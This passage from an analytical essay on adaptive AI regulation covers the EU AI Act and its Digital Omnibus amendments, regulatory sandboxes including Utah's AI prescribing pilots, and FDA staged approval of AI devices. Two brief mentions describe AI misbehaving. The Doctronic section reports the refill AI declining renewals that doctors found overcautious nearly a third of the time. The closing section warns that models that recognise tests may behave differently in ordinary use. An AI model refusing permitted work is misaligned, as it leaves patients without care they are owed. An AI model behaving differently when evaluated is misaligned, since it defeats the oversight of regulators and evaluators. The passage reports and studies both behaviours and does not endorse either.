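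The AI Act does worse on monitoring, since it requires neither real-time data nor machine-readable reports. The Commission can't change the definition of an AI system by delegated act. Schrepel credits the Act with clear indicators, such as the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose and the number of small firms entering the market. But the Act only requires a report to cover these indicators, and no figure triggers a duty to act. After a technological breakthrough, the Commission has to propose amendments only "if necessary", and it decides whether they are.

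Schrepel did the scoring alone, and several criteria require judgement. The shorter article also wrongly says the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, although Article 7(3) of the Act allows removal. A bigger limitation is that the study measures what the laws provide for, not whether anyone uses those provisions, so a law could meet all fourteen criteria and stay the same for twenty years.

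### Four design principles

Schrepel draws four principles from complexity science. Under the first, modular architecture, each law would state which provisions are essential, so that fundamental rights and core definitions change only through legislation while technical thresholds change faster. The second, distributed sensing, means collecting data continuously. Makers of high-risk AI would maintain an interface that lets national authorities see error rates and incidents directly.

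The third principle is that a review can be triggered in several ways. Governments representing at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one, for example, and one would start automatically if harmful incidents reached a set frequency. Emergencies would have a faster procedure. Every scheduled review would end with either a proposal for change or written reasons for keeping the rule. The last principle is institutional memory. Each law would have an expert body that keeps a public record of every change and the reasons for it, and a coordinating board would review all the laws together every three years.

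The duty to give reasons seems the easiest to adopt, because it costs little and needs no new technology. Numerical triggers are riskier. If a certain number of reported incidents leads to stricter rules, companies have a reason to report fewer.

Schrepel acknowledges that this monitoring yields no data on companies that a rule kept from being founded. Comparisons between countries, surveys of entrepreneurs and regulatory sandboxes can give some idea of what was lost. But there is no data on the accidents a rule prevented either, so a rule that works well may look unnecessary when it is reviewed.

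### Air-quality standards and their deadlines

Researchers were studying laws of this kind before they had AI in mind. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental programmes for what they called planned adaptation. To count, a programme had to revise its rules when relevant knowledge appeared and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found only five, including programmes on air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of an International Risk Governance Council conference in London, builds on their work. It also describes what can happen without planned adaptation. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because nobody was sure how strong the castings were. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains.

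At the conference, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the American air-quality standards perhaps the best example of mandatory review. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits for six common pollutants and to review them at least every five years. EPA staff assess the published research, an independent scientific committee checks their work, and the head of the agency decides whether to change each limit.

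The reviews have led to substantial changes. The EPA set the annual limit for fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. But the agency has usually missed its review deadlines, as the record for three of the pollutants shows.

| Pollutant | Years in which the EPA set or reviewed the limit | Longest gap |
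|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 9 years |
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |

Only three of these eleven gaps were about five years or shorter. The deadline still mattered for lead because it gave outsiders grounds to sue. An environmental group and people living near a Missouri smelter sued the EPA for failing to review the limit, and a judge ordered a review. The agency then cut the limit by 90%.

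The recent history of the particle limit is less encouraging, because the EPA has reversed its position as administrations changed, without matching reversals in the science. In 2018 the agency dismissed a panel of outside experts advising on the limit. In 2020 it kept the limit at 12, although its own staff had found that the evidence called that limit into question. The next administration reopened the decision and lowered the limit to 9. In November 2025 the EPA, under new leadership again, asked a court to strike down the lower limit.

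Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University who took part in the 2016 conference, has since applied the idea to AI. His September 2026 paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. For extreme outcomes, it advises regulators to first specify what the extremes are, then use imagined scenarios to prepare for them.

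That exception matters for AI. Researchers can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities, but they have no similar data on pandemics caused with the help of AI.

### What frequent revision costs

Every revision takes away some legal certainty. At the IRGC conference, Oye said that companies dislike changes to rules and expect revisions only to make the rules stricter. Established firms often prefer the existing rules because they have already adapted to them. Regulators also have reasons to resist. They fought hard for the current version and worry that changing it will make the original look arbitrary.

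Wind power gives an idea of how much harm uncertainty can do. The US tax credit for wind farms had a sunset clause, and Congress let it lapse in 1999, 2001 and 2003 before renewing it each time. In the year after each lapse, new installations fell by more than 70%. Losing a subsidy hurts companies more than waiting for a review of a safety rule, so this is close to a worst case.

Schrepel replies that legal certainty doesn't require rules to stay the same. If a law announces its review dates, indicators and procedure, companies can anticipate changes. He gives the example of traffic lights in Amsterdam that adjust their timing when sensors detect waiting cyclists. Many people who use the junctions never notice the changes, and they still know how to behave.

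Laws that schedule their own revision are less like traffic lights than they seem, because the rule for cyclists, to stop on red, never changes, whereas a new testing requirement changes what a company has to do. From a published timetable, the company can learn when a decision will come, but not what it will be. Long transition periods give the company time to adjust, though they also slow the revision down.

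Small firms find it especially hard to keep up with frequent rule changes. Schrepel answers that outdated rules cost them money too, and that revision can relax a rule as well as tighten it. Both points are fair, but companies also have more to lobby for when a revision can relax the rules.

Suppose an industry has a 10% chance of weakening a rule at each review, and nobody later restores it. Over ten years with annual reviews, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

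1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A review every five years would allow only two attempts, and the chance would be 19%. The same arithmetic applies to campaigners who want a stricter rule, but they usually have less money and fewer staff to take part in every review than a large company, which can treat lobbying as a permanent business expense.

In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments should accept revision and reject the idea that they get only one chance to regulate AI. They say early railway authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Legislators may be making a similar mistake about AI, and if so they need to be able to correct it.

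Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit this is difficult, because political agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer to protect it. They don't explain in their short essay how to tell a revision that follows new evidence from one that follows a change in who has power. Their opening example, the EU's decision to revise the AI Act, shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

### Evidence and pressure in the Digital Omnibus

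The Digital Omnibus, the European Union regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules and also changed what the Act requires. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must only support staff in learning about AI, without guaranteeing any particular level of understanding. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance, so fewer products will count as high-risk. Industrial machinery moves from most of the Act to the EU's machinery law, under which the Commission must write corresponding requirements that apply by August 2028. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler paperwork.

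Other changes made the Act stricter. They banned AI that makes sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, and gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines.

The evidence behind these changes is uneven. The late standards and missing national authorities were verifiable problems and a good reason to postpone the rules, but not to narrow them. To justify weakening the training duty, the preamble cites the experience of "stakeholders" and data on the burden for smaller firms. That duty had applied for less than ten months when the Commission proposed to change it.

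The high-risk rules had never applied, so nobody could have measured their benefits. Companies could already estimate what compliance would cost, but a job applicant couldn't report whether the rules had led to fairer treatment. Reviewers who assess a law before it takes effect will therefore tend to hear more about its costs than its benefits.

The AI Act's own timetable didn't start the revision either. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final adoption, the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, after EU leaders called for simpler legislation. The others cover subjects such as farming, chemicals and defence. In July 2025, more than forty European business leaders also publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

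Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write in The Regulatory Review that political commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration, which had apparently pushed the EU to go easier on large American AI companies. The essay gives no direct evidence for this, and the final text only partly fits the explanation. Those companies would have gained most from lighter duties on general-purpose models, but the EU kept these duties largely unchanged and gave the AI Office more power over the companies' products. The change for machinery probably helped European manufacturers more. American pressure may still have affected the timing.

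The new ban is a better candidate for the kind of revision that adaptive regulation promises. The preamble connects it to the Act's annual review of prohibited practices, but the Commission's original proposal contained no such ban. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the ban followed the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Around the start of 2026, Grok had produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. The scandal provided evidence of harm and created public pressure, and it did more than the scheduled review to get the ban adopted.

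Legislators also blocked some of the weakening. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' training duty with encouragement from governments, and to let companies skip registering AI systems used in high-risk areas if they judged the particular task harmless. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in a lighter form. They could do so because the Omnibus went through the ordinary legislative procedure, which lets them rewrite a proposal. Faster procedures offer less of this protection. Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject a delegated act, for example, although such an act couldn't have changed these central duties anyway.

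Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk AI must have a plan for tracking how it performs after sale. The original Act required the European Commission to set a single template for these plans. In one of the least noticed changes, the amendments replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, to give companies more flexibility. If companies then collect different information in different formats, officials will find it harder to compare products and to learn whether the narrower rules have let more harm through.

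## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which selected firms test a product for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. It gives officials evidence before they settle the rules, and they can use it to propose a better rule for everyone. Sandboxes became popular in finance, and governments now use them for AI too.

### The British programme of 2016

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced its sandbox in 2015 and opened it to applications in 2016. A start-up that wanted to offer a new kind of loan normally needed a full licence before it could lend to anyone. In the sandbox, it could try the loan on a small number of customers first.

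To enter the sandbox, a firm had to show that its product was new, that customers stood to benefit, and that the firm was ready to test but needed the FCA's help. The FCA admitted firms in groups. It received 146 applications for the first two groups and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test.

Each firm and an FCA case officer agreed a plan that covered how long the test would last and how many customers could take part. Depending on what the firm needed, the FCA could give it a restricted licence, explain how a rule applied to the product, waive one of its own rules (but not an act of Parliament), or promise not to take enforcement action if the firm kept to the plan.

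Safeguards varied with the product. When firms tested software that gave financial advice, for example, qualified human advisers had to check its recommendations. At the end of a test, the firm wrote a report and could apply for a full licence, change the product or drop it. The FCA hoped to learn which of its rules were blocking useful products and what protection customers would need.

Other regulators quickly copied the programme. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review of the first ten years, the law professor Hilary Allen (2025) cites a 2023 count of about 100 sandboxes worldwide.

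### AI sandboxes in Europe

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, every EU member state must run at least one AI sandbox or share one with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments extended it by a year. Spain set up its sandbox by decree in 2023 and chose 12 high-risk systems to test in 2025. France and Luxembourg already had sandboxes run by their data protection authorities, but these mainly deal with questions about privacy law, so the number of European AI sandboxes depends on whether one counts them.

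An Article 57 sandbox mostly clarifies the rules instead of waiving them. The company and the authority agree on a plan. The authority gives advice during the test and writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its product complies. The company stays liable for any harm it causes, but if it follows the plan and the authority's advice in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act. The authorities must also report each year on what they have learned.

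Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. The regulator picked five products for a first round in December 2024 and seven for a second in 2025. The Airlock does not relax the rules or speed up approval. One of the first products used a language model to answer questions from medical guidelines, and language models sometimes invent facts. Another monitored whether a hospital's AI was getting worse. Invented facts and declining performance are awkward to handle under rules written for devices that behave the same way every day, so the regulator and the companies used the Airlock to try out ways of testing for them.

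### Utah's prescription pilots

American sandboxes tend to go further and suspend rules. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal regulations, renewable up to a total of ten years. States have moved faster, and Utah has gone furthest with medical AI.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend a state rule for one product, but only if the agency responsible for that field also signs the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An applicant first names the rule that hinders it. Outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience then examine the proposal, and the company provides a working version that officials try to break, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Finally, the office and the company negotiate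 an agreement of up to 12 months, which the office can extend twice.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its app could issue new acne prescriptions in Utah under such an agreement. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages.

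| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A monthly sample of 10%, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The AI can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. It must turn away anyone under 18, anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, exclusions the office calls "hard stops".

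If the system fails badly or seriously harms someone, Nolla has 24 hours to tell the state, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. The company must carry insurance or set money aside for claims, and patients can still sue. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, selling patients' data or implying that Utah endorses the product.

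Utah can't suspend federal law. But the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the state's prescription programme, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What a hundred patients can reveal

Suppose Nolla's first 100 patients produce no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^100. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

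(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A system that fails about one patient in 33 could still complete the first stage without a failure. Adding more patients narrows the range of plausible failure rates, but slowly.

| Cases with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
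| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

This may be good enough for acne creams, since a wrong prescription will usually mean irritated skin or spots that don't clear up, but it would be nowhere near enough for a drug that controls heart rhythm. Utah's office requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far.

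An AI could also meet the 95% agreement target by luck. If doctors would agree with it 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of getting at least 95 agreements in 100 cases.

The record on hard stops is likely to be weaker still. A hard stop is only tested when someone who should be turned away uses the app. If four of the first 100 patients should have been turned away and the AI caught all four, it could still be missing about half of such people (1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%). The standard in the office's guidance is no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", but the number of excluded patients among those cases matters more than the total. Officials and auditors can partly fill this gap by testing the system on invented patients, but they won't learn from this how many real patients conceal a pregnancy or don't yet know about it.

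By the third stage, review depends partly on luck. A mistake that nobody notices has a 10% chance of being in the monthly sample. If there are ten such mistakes in a month, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to spot common faults but is likely to miss rare ones.

### Early results from the refill pilot

Utah has a longer record with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot began in October 2025 and covered 191 drugs. To allow it, the state made exceptions to its rules on professional licences, who may do what in medicine, and remote prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

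Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who checked these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two was satisfied. In the 28% of cases where the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it had been too cautious nearly a third of the time.

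These figures are encouraging, but Doctronic's own doctors did the checking and the sample was small. The 97% figure is also generous, because adding another reviewer can raise it but never lower it. The company also said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but the evidence from the first five months would then be about an earlier version of the product.

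At first, Doctronic could apply to move beyond full review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of fewer than two for each of the 191 drugs. The state office has since learned from the pilot and changed the agreement so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions. It has also removed two drugs from the list. It made these corrections within months and without new legislation, as advocates of adaptive regulation want.

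Outside criticism probably helped improve supervision. Utah's Medical Licensing Board said it heard about the pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 the board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce defended its vetting of companies in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) and kept the pilot going. The office and the board then set up a joint working group, which now discusses proposals before approval.

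Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that in October Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually work without human review. The state had less than a year of published evidence from its first prescribing pilot when it expanded the programme.

### What the studies of sandboxes measured

In the best-known study of the British sandbox, Giulio Cornelli and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that didn't, and early entrants with later ones. Because the FCA had chosen both the early and later entrants, any difference between them is less likely to be due to the FCA picking stronger firms. Entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of raising capital by about half and the amount it raised by about 15%. Firms in the sandbox were also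 more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

This is decent evidence that sandboxes help the firms inside them, but it is little evidence about how they affect customers. A sandbox might help a firm raise money because investors understand the product and its legal position better, or because they treat admission as official approval. Allen notes that Cornelli and colleagues don't rule out the second explanation. Cornelli and colleagues also warn that their results don't prove that sandboxes make society better off.

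The FCA's own 2017 assessment focused on similar outcomes, such as getting products to market faster and improving access to finance. It also counted customer protection as a success, partly because the FCA had worked with firms to design safeguards. But the existence of safeguards does not show that they prevented any losses.

A 2019 report by a United Nations office and a Cambridge research centre was less enthusiastic about sandboxes. It found that regulators could usually settle the questions raised in a sandbox without a live test, and that an advice office might achieve similar results for less money. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money their sandbox would need.

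### Allen's objections and the replies

Allen argues that ten years of sandboxes have produced hardly any evidence of public benefit or better regulation, and she gives reasons to expect little of either. Firms choose whether to apply, so regulators learn nothing about those whose products already comply, or about those that insist the law doesn't cover them. After picking a firm, the regulator wants it to do well and becomes its "cheerleader", a term Allen takes from another law professor, Deirdre Ahern. Officials who don't understand the technology may also depend on the firm to explain it. All this raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which the firm steers the regulator towards its own interests.

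Allen's most worrying example comes from Douglas Sarro's research on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. The platforms were supposed to comply with ordinary securities law when they left the sandbox, but they couldn't. Regulators made the exemptions permanent rather than shut down businesses that had customers. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had lost out badly enough to attract public attention.

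The first reply, which Ahern (2025) makes in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, is that small tests limit the damage when a company or a regulator gets something wrong. Ahern adds that experiments give regulators quick feedback on gaps in their rules, and supports sandboxes despite being the source of the "cheerleader" criticism. Another law professor, Wolf-Georg Ringe, argued in 2023 that a sandbox can adjust to new AI much faster than a statute like the AI Act.

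Both are arguments about what a sandbox could do, so they don't supply the evidence that Allen says is missing. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that sandboxes fail, because nobody has run a study that could detect an improvement in regulation, and such a study would be hard to design. Governments rarely have good evidence for the alternatives either.

Allen's main complaint is that sandboxes roll back legal protection, which applies much more to Utah than to Europe. The AI Airlock waives nothing, and Article 57 waives little beyond fines. Allen would probably answer that if advice helps, governments can offer it to every firm without a sandbox. That seems right for questions about what the law means, but advice isn't enough when the law forbids what officials want to observe, as it did with AI prescriptions in Utah.

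Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is also out of date. She doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing any rules, and her examples include a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Models have improved enormously since then. The points about selection and capture don't depend on how good the models are, and better products could even make officials more eager to promote them.

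### Fast tests and slow effects

Nolla could pass through its first two stages in 12 weeks, but only one company would then have new permissions, so it is unfair to compare this with the AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Utah's legislature or an agency would still have to change the rule for everyone else. The office sends legislators its findings every November, so they at least receive the evidence regularly. Working across borders is slower. In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. It received 38 applications, and two firms reached a live test.

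A sandbox does shorten the wait for information, which was the problem in the shower example. It can also give regulators some of the scattered local knowledge that Hayek thought central offices lacked. Utah's officials can find out how patients answer the questionnaire or why a pharmacist sends a refill back to a doctor, which they would not learn from a company's technical documents.

Sandboxes do worst on scope. One of the drugs Nolla's AI can prescribe is clindamycin, an antibiotic. Heavy use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria, and an app that costs $4.99 a month and needs no appointment could greatly increase the number of people taking them. If it did, the overall effect could be harmful even if all 500 patients in the pilot got the right prescription and doctors who checked each case found nothing wrong.

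Effects that depend on other companies are even harder to detect. A pricing agent like those in the experiment described earlier might look harmless in a sandbox if its firm's competitors still set prices by hand. Regulators could test several firms' agents together, but they would have to guess which ones will later share a market.

Regulators could also let a product grow in steps, with the power to stop it at each one, and keep collecting data after the sandbox ends. Utah does this in three stages for one company's patients. This approach still faces the Collingridge dilemma, because effects on a whole market appear only once many people depend on the product. The Canadian regulators didn't use their legal power to shut down the trading platforms.

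## How the US Food and Drug Administration approves in stages

Utah's prescription pilots let an AI treat more patients as evidence builds up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs and medical devices companies may sell, has worked similarly for decades, and people on opposite sides of the argument about AI cite it. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (De Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2023) uses the FDA's approach to medical software as one of six case studies in experimental governance. But *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts how the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime for AI, and the attraction there was that companies would need permission to proceed. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Thierer and Neil Chilson calling the same idea a recipe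 for technological stagnation.

Both descriptions are fair. The law requiring approval rarely changes, but what the FDA lets a company do with a particular product changes step by step, and each step depends on evidence from the one before.

### From animal tests to withdrawal

Congress built most of the system after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred people, and in 1938 Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide later caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs work. These were fixed rules with very long gaps between revisions, but the FDA can learn a great deal about each drug while applying them.

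| Stage | Who takes the drug | What the company is trying to find out | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Animals | Whether it is too toxic to try on people | Block the first human trial |
| Phase I | Usually 20–100 healthy volunteers | What dose people tolerate | Halt the trial |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work | Halt the trial |
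| Phase III | Roughly 300–3,000 patients | Whether it beats a placebo or existing treatment | Halt the trial |
| Review | Trial patients only | – | Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence |
| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | What rare or slow harms it causes | Change the label, require studies, withdraw approval |

Before the large trials, the company and the FDA agree on an end point, the outcome that will count as success. Sometimes they accept a surrogate end point, a quicker measurement that should predict the outcome people care about. For example, a cancer drug may be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

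Surrogate measures can mislead. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection for women at risk of giving birth early, because women who took it in a trial were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The agency required a second trial to confirm that babies benefited. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

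Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^3,000). After a drug goes on sale, the FDA therefore collects reports from doctors and companies and searches health records. These checks can take years to reveal a problem. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the company withdrew it in 2004.

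The FDA also has much less influence over a company after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to run follow-up studies. That figure is discouraging for proposals to release AI early and study it afterwards.

Strict approval requirements also harm patients when they delay useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes.

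### Three routes for devices

The agency asks for less evidence about most medical devices. The riskiest, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials. Most moderate-risk devices go through a quicker route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate, and often doesn't need a clinical trial. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the company can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA writes requirements for the new type of device. Later products can use that device as their predicate.

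Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up, much like the piecemeal loss of wetlands. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant, which came at the end of a long chain of earlier implants, reached American patients through 510(k) without a clinical trial of its own. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation.

### Software that keeps changing

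A pill stays the same from year to year, but a software company may want to update its product every month. Under the ordinary device rules, a company must file a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its AI every quarter might have to file four applications a year, and could easily decide to leave an outdated model in use.

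The FDA's general answer is the total product lifecycle approach, in which it considers how a company designs, tests, updates and monitors a product, as well as the version in the original application. In 2017 it announced an ambitious form of this, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The FDA would assess each company's standards of safety and quality. A company that did well could then release lower-risk software after a shorter review, or none, and would send the agency data on how the software performed.

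The law limited Pre-Cert because it required the FDA to evaluate devices and gave the agency no power to exempt a trusted company from that evaluation. The FDA tried to run the pilot through the De Novo route, which allows it to set special requirements, but found few suitable products. It closed the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such an approach would need new legislation.

Three months later, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a December 2024 document with the same title.

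A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, and says whether they will reach every device or only some sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

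The guidance is only advice, but the plan has legal force. If a company departs from the plan, the device may count as "adulterated" or "misbranded" (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA can then go to court or seize the device. Congress also partly dealt with the problem of accumulating changes. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared an updated version.

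The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself without a human decision, although it suggests that companies limit how far such updates can go. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) discusses similar plans for devices in general.

The agency proposed change plans for AI in April 2019, Congress passed the law in December 2022, and the final guidance followed two years later. The process took 5 years and 8 months, longer than the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. But once a company has a plan, it can update its product as soon as the update passes the company's own tests.

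### Retraining an X-ray reader

One hypothetical example in the FDA's guidance is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The guidance leaves the numbers blank, so the ones here are made up.

Suppose the software finds 85% of misplaced tubes when the FDA authorises it. The company expects to do better with X-rays from more hospitals, so its plan allows retraining on them. The new version must find at least 90% of misplaced tubes, without more false alarms, and the company must show this with 95% confidence. It tests the software on 400 images of misplaced tubes from hospitals that supplied no training data. If *p* is the share it finds and *n* is the number of images, the lowest plausible true rate is roughly

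p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A version that finds 94% has a lower limit of about 91.7%, so the company can release it. A version that finds 92% has a lower limit of about 89.3%, so it fails, even though it is probably much better than the software already in use. The company could test more images if the plan allowed it. But if the company kept retraining the software and checking it against the same 400 images, some version would eventually pass by luck, which is why companies should keep the test images sealed.

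Other changes can fall outside the plan for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The last two rows below adapt the FDA's examples for other devices.

| Change | Inside the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new hospitals' X-rays, with the required results | Yes |
| Support for more X-ray machines, if the plan lists this and performance stays equivalent | Yes |
| Detecting collapsed lungs in the same X-rays, just as accurately | No, because this is a new function |
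| Retraining as planned, but with a different method of deciding the correct answers | No, because the company didn't follow the protocol |
| Giving results directly to patients | No, because this brings risks the plan never considered |

Another FDA example involves something close to emergence. A company retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and discovers that it can now predict instability. Nobody planned this, so the company must submit a new application before advertising the ability. A fixed procedure can therefore handle surprises in a product with one stated purpose, but it works less well when users can find new abilities themselves, as they do with a chatbot.

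### What the record on AI devices shows

By July 2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. About three quarters were for radiology, and the agency had cleared nearly all of them through 510(k). Unofficial counts suggest that only about one in ten newly authorised AI devices has a change plan. Writing a plan takes work, and a company has to know in advance what it will want to improve.

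Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices in a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial. A recall can be for a minor software fix, so these figures don't measure how many patients were harmed. But the number of early recalls suggests that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

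In the same journal, John Lin and colleagues reviewed the public summaries for 691 AI devices. Nearly half didn't describe the study design, and about 95% left out the patients' demographics. The FDA may have seen information that the summaries omit, but a hospital can't judge whether a tool will work on its own patients without knowing who was in the study. The plan in the X-ray example is also limited by the quality of the original evidence.

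So "FDA approval" can mean anything from years of randomised trials to a comparison with an older device. Someone who proposes an FDA for AI should say which they mean.

### Generative AI in 2026

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA had begun to work out how it might evaluate one, and on 18 August it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper contains 26 questions and isn't even draft guidance, so companies have no new rules to follow yet.

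In the paper, the FDA proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that explains medical terms to a patient would face lighter demands than one that orders drugs by itself. The FDA also proposes testing "competency" in a way loosely inspired by how doctors qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* describes two steps, benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

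This approach seems better suited to generative AI than a list of every permitted answer, but the comparison with doctors is imperfect. An examiner can assume that a medical student who passes has a good deal of common sense that the exam never tested. Assuming the same of a model is riskier, because it may answer hard questions well and then fail on something no doctor would get wrong. The risk is greater with models that recognise tests, because they may behave differently in ordinary use.

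Another problem is that a change plan assumes the device maker decides when to update. If a company builds a device on another developer's general-purpose model, that developer may update the model for its own reasons, which could change how the device behaves even though the device maker did nothing. Katten says that device makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

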